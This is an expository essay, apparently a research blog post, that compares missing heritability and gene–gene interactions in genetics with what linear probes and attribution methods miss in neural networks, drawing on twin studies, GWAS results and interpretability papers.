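At a frequency of 50%, this fraction is zero, the case in which a linear probe fails. At 10%, it is $0.64/0.82$, or 78%. The biology is the same at both frequencies, but when 90% of people lack the second variant, the first raises the trait in nearly everyone, so a regression finds a strong average effect.

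A single variant can behave in the same way. Suppose the trait rises with the first copy and falls back with the second, so only people with exactly one copy differ from the rest. A person has exactly one copy when only one parent passed the variant on, so the trait is the XOR of two inputs, whether the mother passed it on and whether the father did. If people mate at random, the formula above applies, with $p$ as the variant's frequency at that position in the genome across the population. The additive effect is zero when $p$ is 50%, and the variance the regression misses is dominance variance instead of epistatic variance.

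An interaction between genetic variants doesn't always look additive when the variants are rare. In *Beneath the surface of the sum*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev uses a trait equal to the number of copies of one variant multiplied by the number of copies of another. Additive effects account for 80% of the trait's genetic variance when both variants have a frequency of 50%, but only 17% when both have a frequency of 5%.

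A more general formula covers both examples. Let $m$ be a variant's average effect and $v$ the variance of that effect from one person to another. For two independent variants with equal frequencies and symmetric roles, the additive share is

$$\frac{2m^2}{2m^2 + v}.$$

It is high when a variant has nearly the same effect in nearly everyone. For the product, the effect has mean $m = 2p$ and variance $v = 2p(1-p)$. A copy at one site has no effect in people with no copies at the other, so when variants are rare, each has no effect in most people and a large effect in a few.

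| Frequency | Additive share, XOR or one copy only | Additive share, product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 30% | 28% | 63% |
| 10% | 78% | 31% |
| 5% | 90% | 17% |
| 1% | 98% | 4% |

Gusev also simulated traits in which every variant acts only through random pairwise interactions with all the others. When variant frequencies spanned the full range, narrow-sense heritability still captured more than 80% of the genetic variance. It captured less than half only when every variant had a frequency below 20%.

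Huang and Mackay (2016, quoted by Gusev) argued that variance components generally don't correspond to how genes act. High additive variance ($V_A$) is therefore poor evidence that genes act independently. This matters most for interventions. When Gusev simulated a trait with a lot of non-additive variance and removed the variants with the largest average effects, the trait often moved in the wrong direction.

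The argument matters less for missing heritability. A GWAS can detect interactions that show up as additive variance, so they can't explain the heritability that is missing. Only interactions that remain in $V_I$, or dominance that remains in $V_D$, can explain it.

### Is the missing part non-additive?

Geneticists who think the variance is mainly additive attribute the gap to small samples, rare variants that older studies did not measure, and twin studies that overestimate heritability. The best evidence for the role of rare variants comes from whole-genome sequences of 347,630 unrelated people, in which Wainschtein and colleagues analysed 40 million variants. They compared the results with estimates from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database. Averaged over 34 traits, the measured variants accounted for 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives, with 68 percentage points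 from common variants and 20 from rare ones.

| Trait | Heritability from relatives | Heritability from whole genomes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 0.882 | 0.709 | 80% |
| Body mass index | 0.392 | 0.339 | 86% |
| Neuroticism | 0.212 | 0.185 | 87% |
| Number of children | 0.152 | 0.075 | 49% |
| Telomere length | 0.377 | 0.127 | 34% |

Both estimates measure narrow-sense heritability, since the model for relatives has separate terms for non-additive effects. A ratio close to 100% therefore shows that sequencing has found the additive variance, but it does not show how much non-additive variance there is. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, by Scott Alexander, describes how both sides of the heritability debate claimed the result as a victory.

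The remaining disagreement is largely about twin studies, which typically estimate heritability at about 50%. Gusev's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* uses three methods to estimate an average narrow-sense heritability of about 30%. Non-additive effects could produce this difference. Fraternal twins share a pairwise interaction only if they share both variants, so they share only a quarter of the interaction variance. The twin formula therefore counts that variance $2(1 - \tfrac14) = 1.5$ times.

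Twin correlations alone can't show how much of a trait's variation comes from additive effects, interactions or environment. Gusev gives an example from a study of school performance, in which the correlations were 0.86 for identical twins and 0.49 for fraternal twins. The formula gives a heritability of 74%. But additive effects of 20%, interactions of 35% and a shared family environment of 30% would produce almost exactly the same correlations. So would an additive trait for which identical twins have more similar environments than fraternal twins.

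Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Heritability*, argues that non-additive effects are the main explanation for personality, mental health and outcomes such as divorce. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who says he is no expert on heritability, accepts the additive account for height, blood pressure and probably IQ. He starts from adoption studies, which find that growing up in the same household does little to make adults' personalities similar. Under an additive model, fraternal twins should then be half as similar as identical twins, or more than half if their parents resemble each other. For personality, they are often less than half as similar.

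In a study of neuroticism that Byrnes cites, the correlations were 0.42–0.49 for identical twins, 0.07–0.14 for siblings and 0.12–0.19 for parents and children. Suppose the true values are 0.45 for identical twins and 0.15 for other close relatives, with no effect of shared environment. If pairwise interactions explain the pattern, the additive share $A$ and the interaction share $I$ satisfy

$$A + I = 0.45, \qquad \tfrac12 A + \tfrac14 I = 0.15,$$

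which gives $A = 0.15$ and $I = 0.30$. The whole-genome estimate of 0.185 is close to that value of $A$. The other reading is that $A$ is 0.30 and that something other than genes adds 0.15 to the resemblance of identical twins. The whole-genome estimate fits this less well, but the two studies may have measured neuroticism with different amounts of error.

Byrnes suggests that genes have roughly additive effects on underlying traits, and that these traits combine nonlinearly to produce outcomes. For example, sports injuries might depend on thrill-seeking multiplied by bone fragility. If a thousand variants affect each trait, there are a million interactions, each far too small to detect.

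This example explains why searches for particular interactions fail, but it doesn't explain much missing heritability, because a product of two traits is close to additive unless the traits vary very widely. If each trait has a standard deviation of $c$ times its mean, the additive share of the variance is $2/(2 + c^2)$, which is 96% for $c = 0.3$ and 67% for $c = 1$.

His U-shaped examples work better. He suggests that people may avoid an activity because it bores them or because it overwhelms them, and end up equally bad at it. Suppose an outcome depends on the squared distance from a sweet spot, and the population's average lies $d$ standard deviations away from it. If the underlying trait is normally distributed and entirely genetic, the additive share is

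$$\frac{2d^2}{1 + 2d^2}.$$

This is zero when the average person is at the turning point, 33% when $d = 0.5$ and 67% when $d = 1$. Byrnes's account therefore requires that opposite extremes or unrelated causes can produce the same outcome, and that the population is centred near the turning point. That is plausible for some diagnoses, but less obviously true of personality scales in general.

The twin evidence is also less consistent than Byrnes's summary suggests. A 2015 meta-analysis of nearly 3,000 twin studies found robust evidence of non-additive effects only for hyperkinetic disorders (roughly ADHD). Byrnes replies that the meta-analysis mixed children with adults, and that children's shared environments would mask the pattern. But he concedes that depression shows little sign of non-additivity in the same data, despite its large missing heritability.

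### Tests for non-additive effects

Pazokitoroudi et al. (2021) used biobank data to estimate the total contribution of dominance to 50 traits, and Palmer et al. (2023) did the same for 1,060. According to Gusev, the average contribution was almost exactly zero. Effects that appear only in people with one copy of a variant therefore can't be widespread among common variants. The test has little power for rare variants, for which 98% of the variance from such an effect would look additive.

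These results don't count against Byrnes's U-shaped model. Squaring a sum of many variants produces a dominance term for each variant but an interaction term for each pair. With 1,000 variants of equal effect, each at a frequency of 50%, dominance would make up only about 0.05% of the non-additive variance.

Direct searches for epistasis have also found very little. Jabalameli and colleagues (2025) found none among about 1,000 common variants associated with height, in 3.6 million people. Fu and colleagues (2023) tested each variant for interactions with all the others at once, which can detect many small interactions if they share a variant. They found, on average, less than one significant case per trait. Byrnes objects that such studies mostly cover traits like height, where he also expects additivity, and that each interaction he has in mind would be far too small to find.

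In two cases, polygenic scores showed little sign of interacting with variants that have large effects, although such variants might be expected to interact most visibly. Gusev describes a study of rare variants linked to developmental delay, whose carriers scored about 0.17 standard deviations lower on a reasoning test. The polygenic score for education made about the same difference to carriers as to everyone else. For breast cancer, one standard deviation of the polygenic score multiplied the odds by 1.44 in carriers of high-risk variants and by 1.57 in other women, a difference that chance could easily explain.

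Another approach is to use neural networks to detect nonlinear patterns. In *Performance of deep-learning-based approaches to improve polygenic scores*, Kelemen, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 28 traits in 125,000 members of UK Biobank. They trained each network with and without its nonlinear activation functions to isolate the contribution of nonlinearity. The nonlinear networks outperformed the linear ones by a median of 6.86%, but reached only 93.2% of the accuracy of an ordinary polygenic score. When environmental variables were added, the nonlinear networks' advantage was 3.77%, and they reached 94.88% of the accuracy of a linear model.

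Even the 6.86% may not all be epistasis. Two measured variants that don't interact may still predict a trait better in combination than as a sum, if each is imperfectly correlated with a variant that affects the trait but is missing from the data. Kelemen and colleagues call this joint tagging. To reduce it, they multiplied each variant by its weight from an existing polygenic score before giving it to the network. The same artefact contributed to the retraction of a well-known 2014 paper that reported many interactions affecting gene activity.

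They also ran simulations to see what the networks could detect:

| Simulated trait | Advantage of nonlinear networks |
|---|---|
| Additive, all relevant variants measured | 3.7% |
| Additive, some relevant variants missing | 1.6% |
| The same, with weighting | 0.2% |
| One third epistatic, with weighting | 2.8% |
| Two thirds epistatic, with weighting | 9.4% |
| Entirely epistatic, with weighting | 9.5% |

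Kelemen and colleagues conclude that interactions contribute little to real traits, but their simulations support this less clearly than they suggest. A simulated trait built entirely from four-way interactions gave an advantage of only 9.5%, so an advantage of 6.86% on real traits isn't obviously small. The simulated traits also differ from real ones in many ways, so this table can't be used to estimate the amount of epistasis. There is firmer support for the practical result that, at this sample size, the networks gained less from their nonlinearity than a good linear method gained from its efficiency.

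Other comparisons gave mixed results. *Machine learning optimized polygenic scores for blood cell traits identify sex-specific trajectories* reports no improvement from nonlinear models for 26 blood cell traits. *Deep integrative models for large-scale human genomics* reports that a deep network outperformed a linear model for type 1 diabetes.

Sample size may explain some of the failures. Researchers studying inflammatory bowel disease built a very small network by grouping genes into known biological pathways and leaving out most other connections. It began to outperform additive models once they trained it on about 3,000 people. A version without nonlinear activation functions did no better than the additive models, so the gain came from nonlinearity. Networks with random connections did even better, so the biological knowledge did not help. Using networks that could represent XOR-like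 interactions, where a variant's effect changes sign, did not help either. This evidence comes from a single cohort, but it shows that a network's failure on a small sample is weak evidence of additivity.

None of these tests covers personality well. In September 2026, Schwaba and colleagues published the largest GWAS of personality so far, combining 46 cohorts. It included over 1.1 million people for neuroticism and roughly 600,000 for each of the other four main traits, according to Live Science (*1 million people's genes reveal the heritability of the Big Five*). Nature Asia reports that the study found 1,260 variants and that common variants together accounted for 7.4–10.6% of the variation in each trait. Twin studies had suggested that genes account for about 50%.

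Michel Nivard, a co-author of the study, told Live Science that rare variants might account for some of the difference, and that twins may rate their personalities as similar for reasons unrelated to genetics. The genetic effects were the same within families as between unrelated people, which makes it unlikely that the GWAS was picking up the influence of parents' behaviour.

Rare variants alone probably can't explain the gap. Relatives share both rare and common variants, so an estimate from relatives should include the additive effects of both. For neuroticism, Wainschtein and colleagues obtained an estimate from relatives of 0.212 (standard error 0.034), less than half the correlation between identical twins. Unless UK Biobank's measure of neuroticism is much noisier than those in twin studies, most of the gap must come from non-additive effects or from non-genetic influences that make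 identical twins alike.

Measuring $V_I$ directly in unrelated people would help decide between them. Hivert and colleagues tried this in 2021, for traits that Byrnes considers more like height than like divorce. Their estimates were too imprecise to show whether interactions mattered, because the contribution of pairwise interactions depends on the square of two people's genetic similarity, which is tiny for unrelated people.

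## How networks differ from genomes

Geneticists find interactions hard to measure because they can only observe the combinations of variants that people happen to carry. Interpretability researchers can change any number inside a network and run it again. This should make some kinds of misses much rarer in networks than in genomes, but other differences make misses more common in networks. No published study appears to compare how much the two fields miss, so most claims about which one misses more are inferences from how the methods work.

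### What corresponds to what

When a researcher correlates one layer's activations with a feature across many inputs, each unit corresponds to a genetic variant, the feature to a trait, each input to an individual, and the dataset to a population. Attribution fits the same analogy if the network's output is the trait.

| Genetics | Probing | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Activation of a unit | Activation of a component |
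| Trait | Feature | Number computed from the output |
| Individual | Input | Input |
| Population | Dataset | Set of prompts |
| GWAS | Testing units one at a time | Patching components one at a time |
| Polygenic score | Linear probe | Sum of the components' scores |
| Epistasis | Feature that depends on a combination of units | Interaction between components |

A linear probe adds up many small contributions, so it corresponds to a polygenic score rather than a GWAS. Most variants fail to reach the GWAS threshold, but that is no reason to expect linear probes to miss distributed features.

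The analogy is weakest in the population being sampled. A GWAS compares many genomes, while a probe is trained on one network's activations across many inputs. A network's weights are the closest thing it has to a genome, since they are the same for every input. Activations are more like gene activity, which differs between the cells of one body even though nearly all of them have the same DNA. A closer counterpart to a GWAS would be to train thousands of networks from different starting points and test which differences in their weights are associated with differences in behaviour.

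The direction of cause and effect also differs. A person's variants exist before the trait develops, whereas an activation and the feature it correlates with both result from the input.

### Interventions, samples and a known function

Patching lets researchers change one part of a network and compare the result with the original, which geneticists can't do with a single variant in a person. Patching also has almost no noise, so one extra run on a given prompt can reveal an effect as small as those a GWAS of 300,000 people often misses.

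Pairs are also easier to test in networks than in genomes. A researcher could patch every pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small, whereas a million independent common variants form about 500 billion pairs. This advantage shrinks in large models, which have too many neurons to patch individually, and self-repair can make even an exact measurement misleading.

Samples are nearly unlimited as well. The largest study of height needed more than five million volunteers, but researchers can run that many sentences through a language model. Sample size is usually limited by the number of labels. In the earlier example of 400 faint neurons, 100,000 labelled examples of each kind would be enough for a probe to reach the best accuracy possible with a weighted sum. But more data doesn't help when both kinds of example have the same average activations. Small samples should therefore explain fewer of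 the misses in networks than in genomes, and how the network encodes a feature should explain more.

Researchers also know the exact function that a network computes, and that function usually has no counterpart to the environmental variance $V_E$. This helps attribution because researchers can use the whole model's performance as a total to compare a circuit with. Geneticists have to estimate their total, heritability, from data on relatives, and they still disagree about missing heritability. Probing has no such total, since researchers usually can't work out how much information a layer holds about a feature just from knowing every weight.

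### Larger swings

A straight line fits almost any smooth curve over a short enough stretch. Suppose an outcome depends on a quantity $z$ as $az + \tfrac{1}{2}kz^2$, where $z$ is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$. The share of the variance that a linear model captures is

$$\frac{2a^2}{2a^2 + k^2s^2}.$$

With $a = k = 1$, this share is 99.5% for $s = 0.1$, 67% for $s = 1$ and 18% for $s = 3$, although the curve is the same in all three cases.

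Most inherited variants change a trait very little, though some rare ones have large effects. Activations often change much more, for example when a unit goes from off to strongly active, or when patching sharply lowers a saturated attention weight. First-order methods should therefore miss more in networks. How much more is unknown, because nobody has put the two kinds of variation on a common scale. Larger changes also make monotonic effects easier to detect.

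### Balanced datasets

An interaction between rare variants can produce a strong additive signal, as in the earlier XOR calculation. Researchers who build datasets for probing often accidentally remove that signal.

Suppose a feature is the XOR of two independent bits, each set in 10% of natural inputs. A researcher collects equal numbers of inputs with and without the feature. Every input with the feature has exactly one bit set. Of those without it, 98.8% have neither bit set and 1.2% have both. A cut-off on the sum of the bits is therefore right 99.4% of the time. If the researcher also makes all four combinations of the bits equally common, a logistic probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

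BlueDot's test sentences had this balance between "food" and "country". By a rough calculation, if only 10% of the sentences had mentioned food, ranking them by their projection onto the food direction would have given an AUC of about 0.9 for "country" instead of about 0.5.

A probe trained on such unbalanced data would detect the feature, but it would still get the order wrong among sentences about food, so it wouldn't show the shape of the feature's code. Balancing is still useful for stopping a probe from relying on an easier feature that happens to occur with the target. Researchers can detect the target and avoid this problem by training a separate probe for each value of the other feature, as Nanda did with odd and even moves in Othello. Geneticists can split their samples too, but they can't choose how common a variant is in the population.

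### Recombination and gradient descent

Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation. According to mixability theory, natural selection therefore favours alleles (versions of a gene) that do well in many different combinations, even if they aren't part of the best one.

*Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution* (2012) describes this process as a game in which genes are the players and alleles are their strategies. For two genes under weak selection, the frequency $x_i$ of an allele changes approximately as

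$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{\sum_j y_j w_{ij}}{\bar w},$$

where $y_j$ is the frequency of partner allele $j$, $w_{ij}$ is the fitness of the combination and $\bar w$ is the average fitness of the population. The sum is the allele's mixability. In the following invented example, the entries are relative numbers of offspring.

| | With $B_1$ | With $B_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| $A_2$ | 0.98 | 1.00 |

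If $A_1$ and $B_1$ each have a frequency of 10%, the average fitness is 0.992 for $A_1$ and 0.998 for $A_2$. $A_1$ therefore becomes rarer, and so does $B_1$ by symmetry, even though they are the best pair. Without sexual reproduction, an organism with both alleles would pass them on together, and its descendants would take over.

When the trait is fitness, a GWAS also estimates an allele's average effect across the other alleles it occurs with. Recombination should therefore favour variants that additive methods can detect. But alleles with a large average effect on fitness tend to spread to the whole population or disappear, and then they no longer vary, so the remaining variation need not be mostly additive.

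Gradient descent adjusts all the weights together, each based on the current values of the others, without reshuffling them as recombination reshuffles genes. It can therefore build groups of weights that only work in combination. This should make interactions more common in networks than in genomes, so one-at-a-time methods should miss more. There is still some pressure for units to be useful independently of each other, because each unit has to be useful on many inputs, and the activations of the other units vary across those inputs.

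Dropout imitates recombination more closely by leaving out randomly chosen units on each training example. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) introduced dropout and reported that leaving out half of the hidden units at a time lowered one network's error from 31.05% to 29.62%. Near its end, the paper notes an "intriguing similarity" between dropout and mixability theory. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* makes the stronger claim that the theory was a motivation for dropout.

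It isn't clear that dropout makes features easier to find. The 2012 paper suggests that sex favours achieving a function in several alternative ways, each using only a few co-adapted genes. In a network, smaller groups would have fewer complicated interactions, but the alternatives would add backups, which patching one component at a time misses. Backups also appear in models trained without dropout.

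### Attribution on networks trained to predict traits

Some geneticists train a network to predict a trait from people's genetic variants, then use attribution to find the variants that affect the trait. If they simulate the trait, they know which variants affect it and can count how many attribution misses.

Sharma, Durand and colleagues (2020), in *Deep interpretability for GWAS*, simulated 10,000 people with 10,000 variants, ten of which affected the trait. They scored the variants with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each activation with its value on a reference input and divides the difference in output among the inputs. On average, the ten highest-scoring variants included 64–70% of those that affected the trait. The number included differed between two networks trained on the same data from different random starting points.

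Nonlinearity can't explain these misses, because Sharma and colleagues planted only additive effects. They drew the effects from a standard normal distribution, so about three in ten would be smaller than 0.4 in magnitude and possibly too weak to detect. The network may also have failed to learn some of the variants, in which case their low attribution scores were correct. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the approach can uncover interactions that a normal GWAS would miss, but they planted no interactions, so the experiment isn't evidence for that. On real diabetes data, the network's scores peaked highest in the same places as those of a linear GWAS.

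*Interpreting artificial neural networks to detect genome-wide association signals for complex traits* (Yelmen, Alver and colleagues, 2024) describes a later simulation that included interactions between variants. The team took the real genotypes of 9,139 people in the Estonian Biobank, with 290,522 variants each, and simulated traits with 100 or 1,000 causal variants. Half of the causal variants acted through interactions of two or three variants, and the other half had dominant or recessive effects. The researchers trained ten networks and kept variants that scored highly across them.

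Integrated gradients produced fewer false positives than logistic regression in most settings, but it generally found fewer true variants too. Both methods mainly found variants that interact, which surprised the researchers.

The simulation's formulas suggest an explanation. They code zero, one or two copies of an allele as −1, 0 and 1, and multiply this code by the size of the effect. One copy of a "dominant" allele therefore has no effect, so dominant and recessive variants behave identically and affect only people with two copies, who make up 1% of the population if the allele has a frequency of 10%. For an interaction, the formulas multiply the codes of two variants. At the same frequency, the average code is −0.8, so each variant in a pair has a strong average effect, and about 88% of the variance from the pair is additive. The interacting variants were thus probably easy for a linear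 method to detect, which makes this simulation a poor test of whether attribution finds what a GWAS misses.

On the real schizophrenia data, conventional methods found no significant variants. Integrated gradients found one region under its strict criterion and seven under a looser one. Yelmen and colleagues suggest that the lack of overlap with the linear results might point to nonlinear effects. But the networks predicted schizophrenia slightly less well than logistic regression, and when a linear study finds no significant variants, its highest-ranked ones may mostly be noise.

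### Recovering interactions from gradients

Arcadia Science's *A quantitative-genetic decomposition of a neural network* (2025) comes closest to directly connecting the two fields. The biotechnology company simulated 10,000 individuals, each with five traits and a single copy of each of 64 variable sites, called loci. Additive effects accounted for 12% to 100% of the genetic variance, depending on the trait. In every trait except the fully additive one, each locus interacted with exactly one other, making 32 pairs. A network with two hidden layers learned to predict all five traits with an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 on individuals not used in training.

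The analysis uses the network's Jacobian, which lists the slope of each output with respect to each input. If the two alleles at a locus are coded as −1 and 1, the slope for locus $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial x_i} = \beta_i + \beta_{ij}x_j,$$

where $P$ is the trait, $\beta_i$ is the additive effect of the locus, $x_j$ is the allele at its partner and $\beta_{ij}$ is the strength of the interaction. If the partner's alleles have frequencies $p$ and $q$, then across individuals the slope has

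$$\text{mean } \beta_i + \beta_{ij}(p-q), \qquad \text{variance } 4pq\,\beta_{ij}^2.$$

Both alleles had a frequency of 50%, so the mean slope should equal $\beta_i$ and the variance should equal $\beta_{ij}^2$. The mean slopes closely matched the true additive effects. The variances followed the predicted curve but were about 0.8 times the predicted values. Arcadia then compared slopes across the four allele combinations for all 2,016 possible pairs of loci to identify which ones interact. The estimated interactions were about 0.86 times their true size. Arcadia suspects that weight decay shrinks interactions more than additive effects.

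These formulas also show why average attribution scores can miss interactions. Because $(p-q)^2 + 4pq = 1$, the smaller an interaction's contribution to the mean, the larger its contribution to the variance. If the partner's rarer allele has a frequency of 10%, the squared contribution to the mean is $0.64\beta_{ij}^2$ and the variance is $0.36\beta_{ij}^2$. At 50%, the contribution to the mean is zero and the variance is $\beta_{ij}^2$.

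A researcher could apply the same idea inside a language model by recording how much each component's gradient varies between prompts, which takes little extra compute once attribution patching has computed the gradients. This extrapolates from Arcadia's tests, which used only inputs with two possible values. If a component can take many values, its gradient can also vary because the output depends nonlinearly on that component. For example, the gradient of $(a-1)^2$ varies with $a$ even though no other component is involved. High variance would therefore identify components for closer study without showing why their gradients vary.

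The main simulation was also unusually clean, with no environmental noise, no correlation between loci and far more individuals than loci. When Arcadia added noise until genes explained only a quarter of the variation, the network's $R^2$ for one partly epistatic trait fell to 0.154, below the 0.197 that additive effects alone could have explained. The network therefore appeared to have learned nothing about interactions, yet Arcadia reports that its gradients recovered both additive and epistatic effects. This weakens the argument that a trait must be additive if nonlinear networks predict it no better than linear models.

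### "Polygenic" behaviour in language models

Some interpretability researchers have borrowed the vocabulary of genetics. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues grouped examples by the gradient of a language model's loss with respect to its weights, on the assumption that examples with similar gradients use the same part of the model. They called a behaviour monogenic if it depends on just one part. Their method assigns each example to one group, so it can't represent a prediction that several parts contribute to.

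Matena and Raffel (2023, since revised) argue in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* that most behaviour is probably polygenic, meaning that it involves multiple factors. For example, an ambiguous sentence should involve at least one factor for each plausible continuation. Earlier work applied gradient clustering only where the model predicted the next word correctly and confidently, which favoured simple linguistic behaviour.

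Their method, NPEFF, starts from the Fisher matrix $F(x)$, which measures how sensitive all of the model's predicted probabilities are to small changes in its weights. For a change $\delta$, the predictions shift by about $\tfrac12\delta^\top F(x)\,\delta$. NPEFF then approximates each example's matrix as a weighted sum of shared components,

$$F(x_i) \approx \sum_j W_{ij}\,h_jh_j^\top, \qquad W_{ij} \ge 0,$$

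where $h_j$ is a direction in the space of weights and $W_{ij}$ is how much example $i$ depends on it. Several components can contribute to the same example. Matena and Raffel can also change the weights along one of these directions to test whether it selectively disrupts the behaviour.

They applied NPEFF to a model with 360 million parameters on tasks such as classifying sentiment and answering trivia questions, using 512 or 2,048 components. They report that it separated behaviours with several factors better than gradient clustering or sparse autoencoders did. A version that uses only the gradient of the top prediction takes less compute, but it missed some of these factors when there were many possible answers.

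"Polygenic" is a loose analogy here. A polygenic trait depends on hundreds or thousands of variants, while NPEFF extracts a limited number of factors that recur across examples. It also minimises squared reconstruction error, so it may leave out factors with small contributions, much as PCA does. A behaviour that depended on thousands of tiny effects would still be hard to describe with NPEFF.

### Many weak causes or a few strong ones

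Some critics of interpretability think networks are at least as diffuse as genomes. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe AI models as complex systems with "countless weak nonlinear connections between huge numbers of components". They doubt that anyone can condense terabytes of weights into an explanation a person can grasp, and warn that a summary would lose the rare cases where many risks arise. Their description of AI models resembles the omnigenic model that Boyle and colleagues proposed for complex traits.

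This is mainly an argument against explaining behaviour through individual components. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons and usually looks for directions in activation space, as a linear probe does. If they are right, attribution should miss a great deal, but a probe trained on the whole layer might not.

*Why I'm bearish on mechanistic interpretability* argues more broadly that the traces training leaves in a network need not be concentrated in any one place, in either the weights or the activations. One commenter accepts this for weights but not for activations, because a model benefits from recognising when a concept applies, and later computations can all use the same signal instead of keeping separate, incomplete copies. This seems a good reason to expect some concentration, although backup components show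 that models do keep copies.

The opposite view is that a few large causes usually dominate. A slow computer program often spends most of its time in one or two loops, so a programmer can fix those and ignore the rest. Some interpretability researchers similarly expect a minority of circuits to account for most of a language model's behavior.

The available numbers support this view for narrow tasks. Known circuits typically explain well over half of the variance in a behaviour, whereas the locations that geneticists had linked to height by 2014 explained only about a sixth. This comparison isn't fair, though, because researchers choose tasks on which they expect to find a circuit, and completing one type of sentence is a much narrower outcome than height.

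Both views can also be right about the same system. Slate Star Codex's *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018) suggests that many problems outside genetics have many small causes, but notes that depression differs in that multiple sclerosis might explain less than 1% of its variation across a population, yet be almost the entire cause in a few patients. A network component that matters on only a few prompts would likewise look unimportant when its effect is averaged over many prompts.
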